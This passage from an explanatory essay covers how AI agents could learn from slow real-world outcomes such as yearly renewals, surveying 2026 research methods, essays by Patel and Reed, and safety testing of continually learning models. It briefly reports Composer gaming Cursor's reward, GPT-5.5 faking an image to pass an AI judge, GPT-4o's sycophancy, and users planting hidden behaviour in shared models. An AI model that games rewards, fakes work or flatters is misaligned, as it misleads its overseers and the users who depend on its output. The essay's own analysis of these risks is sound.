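Frequent updates also make the real outcomes harder to interpret. A customer who stays for a year has dealt with twelve versions of the agent, and the renewal reflects all of them. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem for long experiments in which the product keeps changing. The company could keep a small random group of customers on one version for the whole year. Their renewals would test the predictions for that version alone, but those customers would miss a year of improvements.

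### Training can break the relationship

One workshop participant described how an early measure can stop predicting the late outcome once a team tries to raise the measure itself. Suppose past experiments show that people who use an app on day 7 are more likely to use it on day 60, so the team sends everyone a notification every seven days. Use on day 7 goes up, but the people who respond to a reminder aren't the committed users in whom the team first saw the relationship.

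An agent in training can find such shortcuts without anyone intending it, as Composer did when it gamed Cursor's reward. Training favours whatever scores best, and the best scores may come from the index's mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes to the billing agent's behaviour. Twenty of them raise renewals by three points, and the index predicts this correctly. Another twenty only make customers log in more often, but the index predicts that they will raise renewals by four points. The other 960 have no effect, and the index scores them at zero. The index is right about 98% of the changes, but none of the twenty it scores highest raises renewals.

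Agreement between early and late decisions in past tests, such as Netflix's 95%, doesn't guarantee that an index is safe to train on. Those tests compared changes that people had proposed, often for good reasons. Training searches through far more possibilities and keeps the ones that score highest on the index.

A company can reduce the risk by refitting the index on the real outcomes of agents trained against it. In the example, the first renewals would show that customers who log in more often under the new agent are no more likely to renew, and the refitted index would stop rewarding those twenty changes. But this correction takes a year, and correcting the next shortcut could take another year.

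Intermediate results can shorten that wait. The company could compare predictions made on day 30 with what customers do after three and six months, and stop the training if the two diverge. In the Facebook case, this would have worked only if the decline began well before two years. Participants in the workshop agreed that companies need at least some long experiments to validate an index, and that even a few are very valuable.

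## Learning more from each outcome

A company that has to wait for outcomes can try to learn more from each one. It can have the agent retry the task, write down a lesson for later use, aim the correction at the step that went wrong, or build a simulation for the agent to practice in. The agent could then improve more in each of the year's few cycles, though results would not arrive any sooner.

### Retrying a task from a saved copy

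When a user judges one finished piece of work, the verdict may reveal what was wrong with it, but it doesn't supply a better attempt to learn from. In November 2026 Tan and colleagues proposed a way to produce the missing attempts, which they call Self-Rewarded Exploration:

1. The system saves a copy of the agent's files before the task starts.
2. The agent does the task once for the user, who gives a score and a comment.
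3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the task, the attempt and the feedback, and writes a rubric of 4 to 12 checkable criteria.
4. The agent retries the task seven times in isolated copies of the saved files, without seeing the feedback.
5. The frozen model grades each retry three times against the rubric, and the median grade becomes the reward.
6. The training program compares the seven rewards with one another, as in GRPO, and updates the weights.

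The user's score shapes the rubric but isn't used in the last step, because the model grades more generously than the user. In a check on 100 tasks, the attempt made for the user was clearly better than its group's average on 54. When Tan and colleagues mixed the user's score with the model's grades, 29 of those 54 attempts appeared worse than average, so training would have discouraged good work.

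The method was tested on DEAL, a collection of 4,200 tasks in AI research and office work. The research tasks, such as checking a paper's claims against its code, are split into 1,800 to learn from and 200 for a final test. The office tasks, such as building a spreadsheet from company files, are split into 2,000 to learn from and 200 for the test. Tasks share files and procedures, so experience with one can help with another. A larger model plays the user, scoring each result against a hidden rubric and writing a comment.

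The comparison included the unchanged agent and three ways of learning from single attempts. CASCADE retrieves successful past cases, EvoSkill turns feedback into written skills, and REINFORCE++ trains the weights on each attempt and its score. These are the results for the small model Gemma4-E4B-IT, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | Research: gain while learning | Research: final test | Office: gain while learning | Office: final test |
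| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged agent | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

With a stronger model, Qwen3.5-9B, Self-Rewarded Exploration also scored highest on all five test sets, three of which came from outside DEAL. The extra attempts added fairly little time because they ran alongside training. On the research tasks, the whole run took 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 18 hours for REINFORCE++.

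The method also needed fewer verdicts. After 500 research tasks it scored 34.6 on the final test, not far below the 37.0 that REINFORCE++ reached after 1,800. But the first 100 verdicts brought almost no improvement, and a company with slow outcomes would still have to wait for them.

Saved copies could be especially useful when outcomes are late. If a renewal fails after a year, the record of the original work comes from a very old version of the agent. But if the company still has the code from before the change, the current agent can retry the task, which gives on-policy data from an old outcome. The company would have to keep a copy for every unresolved task, which would be 600,000 copies in the earlier example.

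### When self-grading cancels the benefit

More attempts help only if the model can tell which are better. Tan and colleagues assume that

self-assigned grade = true score + shared bias + individual error

The shared bias is harmless. If the model adds 20 points to every retry, their order and their distances from the average stay the same. The individual errors can make a bad retry look good. If none of them exceeds ε, choosing the retry with the highest grade is sure to beat a single attempt, on average, when

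expected best score among the retries − expected score of one attempt > 2ε

In the check on 100 tasks, the best of seven retries scored 30 points more than an average one, so the benefit was certain for errors of up to 15 points. With two retries the advantage was 12 points, and errors of more than 6 could cancel it. This is a worst-case condition, and the actual losses were smaller:

| Retries | Best retry, compared with the average | Retry chosen with the user's feedback | Retry chosen without it |
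| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | +12.2 | +9.9 | +7.6 |
| 3 | +18.9 | +14.6 | +10.7 |
| 5 | +26.3 | +18.6 | +13.2 |
| 7 | +30.1 | +20.3 | +14.1 |

Choosing a good retry is easier than training on all of them. Agents trained with three and five retries per task scored 33.9 and 36.5 on the final research test, both below the 37.0 of REINFORCE++, which had one attempt and a real score. The method beat REINFORCE++ only with seven retries. The averages from smaller groups were probably too noisy to make up for losing the real score.

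About four fifths of the full method's gain over the unchanged agent didn't depend on user feedback. When the model wrote its rubrics from the task description alone, the trained agent still reached 37.4, and a company could get that gain without waiting for any outcome. The feedback contributed the rest, mainly by revealing requirements that the task description left out. In one case, the user's comment corrected a rubric that rewarded code for matching a specification, when the job was to report whether the code matched.

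Comments seem to matter more than scores. After 320 tasks, the agent scored 28.2 without any feedback and 29.1 with scores alone. With both scores and comments, it reached 32.6 after 300 tasks. Many late outcomes are like a score without a comment. For example, a customer who cancels without giving a reason provides little material for a rubric. If the customer complains that the renewal price was wrong, the model has a criterion it can check in every retry.

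Wrong feedback can also enter the rubric. In one test, a misleading comment reversed the meaning of a ranking, and the reversed order ended up in the rubric even though the task description defined the ranking correctly. Still, agents that received misleading comments on 80% of tasks scored 29.0, slightly higher than agents with no feedback.

### Writing lessons down

An agent can write a lesson from the record of a conversation and its result, even when the company can't restore the task for a retry. In the July 2026 study by Tablan and colleagues, which kept the weights frozen, each lesson is one rule in the form "when this happens, do that". If the only feedback is that the agent failed, the agent may record what to avoid, but not a guess at the right answer that it can't verify.

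The table shows the results for the study's 97 banking requests over four rounds. A correction is the right sequence of actions, which the agent received after a failure. Even the agent without lessons could search about 700 policy documents.

| | Mistral Large: success rate | Mistral Large: requests solved at least once | Claude Sonnet 5: success rate | Claude Sonnet 5: requests solved at least once |
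| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lessons | 6.4% | 13 | 24.8% | 40 |
| Verdict only | 10.3% | 16 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 | 39.7% | 62 |

The main difference was on the 84 requests that Mistral Large never solved without lessons. The agent solved 22 of them with corrections but only 5 with verdicts alone. A verdict helps an agent repeat a success it has already had, while a correction can teach it something it would not have found. However, the agent with verdicts alone repeated 88% of its successes in the next round, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections.

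A company could therefore learn more from a slow outcome by finding out the right answer when the outcome arrives. For example, after waiting a year to learn that a renewal failed, it could look up the contract in minutes and find that the price was $480 but the system charged $500. That is much closer to a correction than the failed renewal alone, which only shows that something went wrong.

The lessons also worked for a different model. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with rules Sonnet wrote, and Sonnet succeeded 31.4% of the time with Mistral's rules. This is useful when the company replaces its base model before outcomes arrive.

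But the same requests appeared in every round, so the study measures learning about recurring situations and provides little evidence about new ones. The verdicts were also always correct, while Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that in real deployments they can be late, missing or wrong.

### Keeping a lesson on trial

An agent can draw a false lesson from a single outcome. If a customer leaves after the agent sends an invoice on a Friday, the agent might conclude that Friday invoices drive customers away and apply this to everyone. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes StepLearn, a method that guards against such mistakes by testing each lesson before the agent relies on it.

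After an informative step, such as one that produces an error message or changes the page, a small model writes a hypothesis that states when it applies, what to do, and what should happen as a result. The agent can use the hypothesis from the next step until the end of the current task. The system also keeps a second copy to test, hidden from the agent. Whenever the agent later takes a matching action in another task, the system records the hypothesis's prediction before the action and compares it with what happens.

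The lesson becomes available for all future tasks once at least two later tasks have confirmed it and at least 67% of the clear results agree with it. A lesson with one contradiction therefore needs three confirmations. The task that suggested the lesson doesn't count, and no task counts twice. The system keeps checking accepted lessons and withdraws those that stop helping.

StepLearn went through 155 browser tasks and 134 household tasks described in text, five times each:

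| Average success rate | Browser tasks | Household tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, no learning | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, best earlier method | 55.6% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, StepLearn | 59.9% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, no learning | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, best earlier method | 55.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, StepLearn | 57.8% | 88.1% |

Removing the later checks on accepted lessons lowered GPT-5-mini's average on household tasks from 84.0% to 76.4%, with a sharp drop in the last round. This suggests that bad lessons can seriously harm performance. The experiments didn't include a version that accepts every lesson without a trial, so the effect of the trial itself is unknown.

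StepLearn can usually check a prediction within a step. When outcomes take 60 days, that check could add another 60, because a lesson learned from a failure on day 60 and tested only on later work couldn't be confirmed until day 120. A company could shorten the wait by using the lesson to make predictions about work that is already finished but whose outcome isn't yet known. If the lesson is that billing changes go wrong without a renewal test, the company can list the unresolved changes that skipped the test on day 60 and track how they turn out over the following days. The results could still mislead, because the agent may skip the test mostly on changes that are risky for other reasons.

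### Correcting the step that went wrong

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise correction than a single score for a whole attempt. The company used it alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and then finishes the job with hundreds of valid calls. The final reward is high, so training on that reward alone barely discourages the error.

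Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of the available tools, just before the mistake. The hint makes the model less likely to pick the unavailable tool and more likely to pick a valid one. For that turn only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint. If the unavailable tool had a probability of 30% without the hint and 2% with it, training would push the 30% towards 2%. The rest of the attempt would be trained only on the ordinary reward.

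Cursor applied this to coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but doesn't report how much the technique alone improved the model. The method also needs a person or another program to locate the mistake and write a useful hint, which is easy when there is an error message.

This method may also be easy to use with some very late outcomes, because the delay matters less than whether the company can trace the outcome to a decision. If a renewal fails and the company uses the version history to trace the failure to one line of code, it knows where in the old record to insert "test an annual renewal". If a complaint could have had ten causes, the company doesn't know where to insert a correction.

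### Learning to work without the notes

Cursor's technique is a narrow form of self-distillation, which trains a model to act as if it had certain information even when that information isn't provided. The podcaster Dwarkesh describes the broader version in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. After a long session, an agent's context contains what it has learned about a company and its work. The original model is then trained to make similar choices to the agent's without that context, so that the knowledge no longer takes up room there.

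One version, which Tan and colleagues tested, gives each token the signal

signal = ln(probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it)

Suppose feedback about a failed renewal raises the chance that the agent starts writing a renewal test from 10% to 60%. The signal for that action is ln(60/10), or +1.79. If the feedback lowers the chance of reopening an irrelevant file from 20% to 5%, the signal is ln(5/20), or −1.39. One late outcome can produce a separate correction for every token of an attempt.

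Dwarkesh points out that once the student makes an error, it continues along a path the better-informed teacher would never have taken, so the corrections after that point are much less useful. One remedy is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onwards.

Results for self-distillation are mixed so far. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten self-distillation methods with GRPO on four sets of agent tasks and three model sizes. Every method beat GRPO in at least one of the twelve combinations, but only two beat it on average, scoring 54.3 and 51.3 against GRPO's 49.7. Some runs that ended well were unstable during training. In the DEAL research tasks, self-distillation on the same seven retries scored 26.1 on the final test, compared with the 41.2 that Tan and colleagues got by grading the retries.

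The comparison by Zhong and colleagues is somewhat unfair to self-distillation as a way to learn from deployment, because GRPO had repeated, scored attempts at each task, which real customers don't allow. The DEAL result is more relevant, but it comes from one method and one small model.

Self-distillation can also make a mistake hard to remove. Dwarkesh imagines an agent at the end of 2027 that works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, training transfers what the agent learned that week into its weights. If the week's work included the faulty renewal code, the user would probably approve it, and the habit that produced the code would enter the weights a year before anyone saw the result. Removing the habit would take more training, whereas a company can delete a bad note in seconds.

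### Practice in a simulation

Another idea, which Dwarkesh calls "dreaming", is for the agent to build a simulation from its limited real experience and practise there. An early example is EfficientZero, a game-playing program. It needed little real experience because it played dozens of simulated steps for each step in the real game. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice who had also had two hours.

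A company's customers are much harder to simulate than an Atari game, but language models can already imitate some of the software that agents use. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts the responses an agent would get from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a 2026 system called DreamGym in which one model generates the next state and the reward while another learns from them. Agents trained this way improved on WebArena-Lite, a set of browser tasks, without visiting the real test sites during training. In another system, Simia-RL, training on simulated office tasks worked better than training on the real ones, perhaps because the simulated responses were more consistent.

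In these systems, a separate model usually simulates the environment. *EnvACE* (2026) is closer to dreaming because the agent itself simulates the environment's responses, and training improves its simulations and actions together.

The main danger is that the simulator produces responses no real system would give when an agent tries something missing from the records used to build the simulator. A simulated customer might pay a double charge without complaint because the records contain no customer who was charged twice. More practice would then reinforce the agent's mistake.

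Real outcomes can keep a simulation accurate, and each one may then improve a large amount of simulated practice. In *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), coding agents write and refine a robot control program in simulation, and a real robot runs it after each round. Where the robot's behaviour differs from the prediction, the agents correct the simulated physics or the task rules, then refine the program again. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI research. A frozen model predicts how proposed experiments will turn out, and the system runs a few of the most promising ones and adds their results to the records the model uses to make predictions.

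A billing company could likewise use each batch of renewals to correct its simulated customers, then let the agent practise on the corrected simulation for the next 60 days. The agent could learn to avoid every kind of failure that the renewals had revealed, but it would still need real customers to discover kinds of failure that were in neither the records nor the simulator.

### Tests with a real delay

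The tests by Zhao and Zhong, like those by Tan and Tablan, give feedback as soon as a task ends, or earlier. Zhao and Zhong's tests measure how few outcomes an agent needs to learn, but they don't measure the effect of waiting for those outcomes.

Some newer work includes delayed outcomes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), an overview of self-improving AI, lists a benchmark called FinEvolveBench, whose outcomes are delayed and noisy. In *LARC*, Zou and Donz (2026) replayed public records of automated software test jobs in their original order. A model tried to predict each job's result and received the actual result only once it had arrived in the original timeline. This feedback updated a small set of numbers attached to the frozen model.

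In a simpler test with immediate feedback, two such updates had reduced errors by 25 and 37 percentage points, depending on how the model had been trained beforehand. In the replay, keeping the updates made the predictions worse, with an average error of 0.181, compared with 0.127 when the model was returned to its original state. Delay may not be the main cause, because some updates failed to reduce the error even on the results they came from. But the experiment shows that success with immediate feedback may not carry over to a realistic stream of work.

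In the clearest success, the outcomes arrive after about a day. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to forecast real events, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas would fall in a certain range. At 8 pm each day, the system collects about 500 questions. The agents search the web and give probabilities, and the system stores their complete attempts. At 8:30 pm the next day, it looks up the answers, adds the rewards to the stored attempts and updates the weights. Three open models became more accurate over successive rounds, and their stated probabilities became more reliable.

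Unlike most work, a weather forecast doesn't affect the outcome, so an agent can make many separate forecasts of the same event and score them all against what happens. This lets Han and colleagues train an agent on repeated attempts without saved copies or self-grading. A billing agent can't do this with renewals, because its invoice affects whether the customer stays, so the outcome can be used to score only the invoice it sent.

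## Whether slow outcomes limit AI progress as a whole

Two essays published in 2026 argue that agents can't practise many of the most valuable skills on copies of a task, and that AI progress as a whole will therefore depend on slow experience in the real world.

### The argument that they do

Dwarkesh Patel observes that agents have improved more slowly at operating websites and apps than at coding, although it is easy to check whether an order went through. Patel argues that fast progress also requires a task to be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts at once on identical copies of the environment, as they do with code. Amazon would block a thousand agents that all tried the same checkout. Developers can build imitation shops and email services for agents to practice on, but building them currently takes a lot of work. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly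 once AI can build these imitations.

Nobody can build such a copy of a court or an election. Patel lists building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and getting a candidate elected as skills that agents can't practice through mass repetition. Each attempt has to happen in the world, and the result may take months or years, so nobody can vary one action thousands of times to see whether it mattered. By Patel's rough figure, training also needs a million times as many examples as a person does, so an agent that learned from a few verdicts a year would learn very little. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 agents could still be improving, mainly through their work for users, and doesn't conclude that progress will stop.

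*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the forecast, held by many people in AI, that once AI systems can do AI research, they will quickly improve themselves inside a data center until they surpass people at everything. Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the records their models would need to practise on. For example, the internet contains plenty of writing about how to win elections, but no record of the steps. Reed compares this to learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

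Reed argues that better learning methods wouldn't solve this, because they can't extract anything from data that doesn't exist. Simulations wouldn't solve it either, because researchers in a data center couldn't tell whether success in a simulated election meant success in a real one. Some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, customers reveal what they will pay for only when someone offers it. Reed concludes that AI must practice in the real world and in "serial time". The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In Reed's view, an isolated AI would raise its test scores without becoming much more capable in the real world. As a small example, Reed notes that maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automated graders accepted on a software benchmark.

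### Delay, missing data and poor simulation

These essays combine three claims: that results come late, that records are missing and that simulations are poor. Each can be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Work | Late result? | Missing records? | Hard to simulate? | How an agent could learn it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending a probe to Jupiter | Yes | No | No | Calculate the flight |
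| Using a company's private booking system | No | Yes | No | Practise on a copy |
| Telling a new joke | No | No | Yes | Try it on many audiences |
| Winning renewals for a new kind of product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deploy and wait a year |

Most of Reed's examples concern missing records and poor simulation rather than slow outcomes. A knife fight, one of the skills Reed mentions, is over in seconds. Reed also describes spending weeks planning for the board game Twilight Imperium and having each plan fail within minutes because the other players did something unexpected. But a game lasts about twelve hours and has a clear winner, so an agent playing real opponents around the clock could complete 730 dependent cycles a year.

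Wide deployment would supply the missing records, and could do so within days where results come quickly. Waiting for results still limits progress only where they arrive late, nobody can simulate them and no early sign predicts them well. Patel's examples probably meet all three conditions, but much of the economy doesn't. Delay alone therefore supports a narrower conclusion than either essay reaches.

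### Whether skills carry over from checkable tasks

According to Patel, AI companies are betting that training on enough varied, checkable tasks will produce an agent that can plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills as it works. Such an agent would already be competent when it started a slow job, even one it couldn't practise, such as an election campaign. It would then need few outcomes to learn from, because the number needed depends on how much of the task is unfamiliar.

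Patel doubts that skills transfer this well and cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts may get worse when they work with longer ones. This is weak evidence, as Patel half admits. Amodei was talking about how much text a model handles at once, which has little to do with how long a result takes. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, training on shortened tasks also helped with longer ones, which suggests that skills can transfer, although the short and long tasks had the same rules.

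Reed's evidence comes from Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks. The company says an engineer spends about a week on each task to correct a single failure seen in a leading model. If skills carried over freely between tasks, developers wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) makes the same point about the suppliers that teach models to use browsers and Excel. But Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, before release, so buying this training doesn't prove that models generalize badly.

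In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation in Asterisk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count heavily against such a limit. One reader of Reed's essay suggested that transfer might come suddenly, because neural networks sometimes start to generalize abruptly after long training, but nobody knows how much training that would take.

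Agents may not need much transfer if they can learn a slow job in parts. Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), a reply to an essay by Patel, uses the example of preparing someone's taxes. The whole job may take hours, but a developer can check whether the agent found each receipt and filled in each box, and train it on those steps separately. The same approach would work for much of the billing agent's job, but a developer can't check early whether the customer will still want the product next year.

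### Learning within one long job

An agent might also learn a job the way a new employee does, by remembering what has happened. If six months of work fit into its context, it could adapt to a company without changing its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called continual learning a distraction for researchers. Lambert thinks developers only need to keep scaling up current systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

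Patel objects that context takes up too much memory, but doesn't think this is the main obstacle, and methods for compressing this memory already exist. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, uses 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, so a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. Its weights hold only 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. An agent that handled 100,000 tokens each working day would fill 12.5 million tokens of context in six months (125 working days). The largest contexts in early 2026 held one or two million.

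Patel also doubts that notes can replace practice. In his example, each student tries the saxophone once and writes down what went wrong for the next beginner to read. Patel thinks no series of notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. Mowshowitz is less sure, because an agent can read millions of words, write its own tools and retry from exactly the same state.

A longer memory only partly helps an agent learn from delayed outcomes. An agent that served one customer for a year could learn from that customer's complaints as they arrived. But the customer would decide whether to renew only at the end of the job, so the agent could apply that lesson only to other customers.

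### Many copies and few outcomes

People become good lawyers without seeing thousands of verdicts. In a reply to Patel that Mowshowitz reproduces, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks they learn mostly by judging for themselves, or hearing from colleagues, whether something went well or badly, and then adjusting efficiently. Greenblatt sees no reason why reinforcement learning couldn't work in a similar way. Current AI judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each example than people do, but he regards these as differences of degree that are already shrinking.

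Judging work reliably was still a problem in mid-2026. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that inspected freelance work done by other AI models. The developers adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for older models matched that of human judges. It then accepted 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D file and see that the 3D model was crude. An agent trained on this judge's verdicts could learn to produce more fakes.

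People also take a long time to learn work whose outcomes arrive late. Mowshowitz notes that an American doctor needs four years of college, four of medical school and four of residency. Much of that training replaces late outcomes with quick feedback, such as a supervisor's correction during an examination. Agents can learn from experts too, but experts can teach only what people already know.

Agents have an advantage over people because they can share what they learn. Suppose a lawyer gets four verdicts a year, or 40 in ten years. A thousand copies of an agent working at the same pace would get 4,000 verdicts in one year. If the agent learned as much from each verdict as a person does, it could have far more experience than any lawyer after one round of verdicts. Slow outcomes therefore limit how often an agent can test a new approach and correct the resulting mistakes, but they don't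 cap its skill at the human level.

Adding copies also helps less as their number grows. Patel expects the first thousand agents in a consulting job to learn a great deal and the next thousand to learn less. If a problem arises in one job out of 1,000, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 jobs and will almost certainly appear in 10,000. A million more jobs would reveal only rarer problems.

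Automated AI research might find better ways to learn from few outcomes. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave this possibility as his main reason for disagreeing with Patel in 2025. Patel gave AI a 50% chance of learning on the job as well as people do by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

Reed answers that AI researchers shut in a data center couldn't tell which learning method was best without varied real problems to test methods on. But they could use past problems. A company already has records of how thousands of renewals turned out, and a researcher can replay them in their original order, as Zou and Donz did with software test jobs. This would show which method predicts late outcomes best in hours instead of years. It couldn't show how customers would have reacted to an agent that behaved differently.

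### What the record shows

If agents could learn most professional work only from outcomes that take months, they should have improved at it slowly. The Remote Labor Index partly tests this. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human judges compare each agent's result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

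When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, the best score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. This last and largest rise took about four months, which is too short for even one cycle that depends on outcomes that take six months.

No published evidence connects these gains with outcomes that took months to arrive. The Center for AI Safety tested newer models in July and also gave them a better setup. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This criticism is a quick substitute for a real client's reaction. Projects that took people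 longer were no harder for the agents, so work that is slow for a person isn't necessarily slow for an AI to learn.

The rise is strong evidence against the broad claim that agents can't get good at paid work without experience of slow outcomes. It supports Greenblatt's view that something other than learning on the job held agents back on many tasks. But it doesn't show whether skills carried over from checkable tasks, because developers may have trained their models directly on design and animation.

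We also learn little from the index about work whose results come late, because judges see only what the agent delivers. If a client discovers months later that a jeweller can't make the ring from the agent's 3D design, the score stays the same. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

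Agents do worse when the work depends on more context. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested them on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65% on the scoring criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

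Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe the wider pattern in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) as a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This supports Reed's doubts about training on whatever a program can score. But open-ended work isn't always slow to judge. An experienced researcher can read a research plan and find its main weakness within an hour. So unclear standards or missing context could cause the chasm even if every result arrived the same day. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organizations than on the models' abilities.

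A direct test would compare agents with experienced staff on a delayed outcome. For example, a company could randomly assign new customers to agents or staff and count renewals after a year. If agents trained only on quick tasks kept as many customers as the staff, their skills would have carried over to this slower work. If they kept fewer, the company could count how many rounds of renewals they needed to catch up.

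### Safety testing when an agent keeps changing

If deployment does become the main source of learning, developers will have to change how they test for safety. They now usually train a model, test it and then release it with fixed weights. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) argues that this sequence will stop making sense once a model changes every day in response to millions of sessions. A test before release would cover only the first of many versions. Patel therefore thinks writing the current sequence into law would be a mistake, and suggests that any government inspections be monthly or quarterly.

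The computer scientist Yejin Choi raised a similar concern at Davos in January 2026. Machine learning students are taught never to mix training with testing, Choi said in remarks reported by Transformer, and a model that keeps learning after it is tested may no longer behave as it did in the tests. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that regulators have found even static models hard to handle.

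Learning from users also creates new risks. Patel asks how developers would stop users from planting hidden malicious behaviour in a shared model, and knows of little research on keeping a model's values stable while its weights change. Competition could make these risks worse. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, that delay would mean four months of lost learning and give a rival with a worse model time to catch up.

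However, a company can update a model often and still keep training separate from release. Cursor tests each version of Composer before users get it, even in a five-hour cycle. A company could also train every day but release only a version that has passed longer tests. Longer tests add relatively little delay for agents whose outcomes already arrive late, so the pressure to skip them will be strongest for products that learn from quick reactions.

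Short tests can still miss serious faults, as OpenAI found when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Periodic inspections can miss them too, and they also leave long gaps between checks. A model that changes daily goes through about 90 versions between quarterly inspections, and one that changes every five hours goes through more than 400. A fault that appeared the day after an inspection could remain in use for three months. Inspections would therefore work better alongside tests of each release than in place of them.

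Separate versions for each customer would be harder to test. Patel expects large companies to have their own continually updated copies of a model. If a developer served 1,000 such companies and updated each copy daily, it would have 1,000 new versions to test every day. Automated tests could probably handle that number, but expert testers could examine only a small sample.
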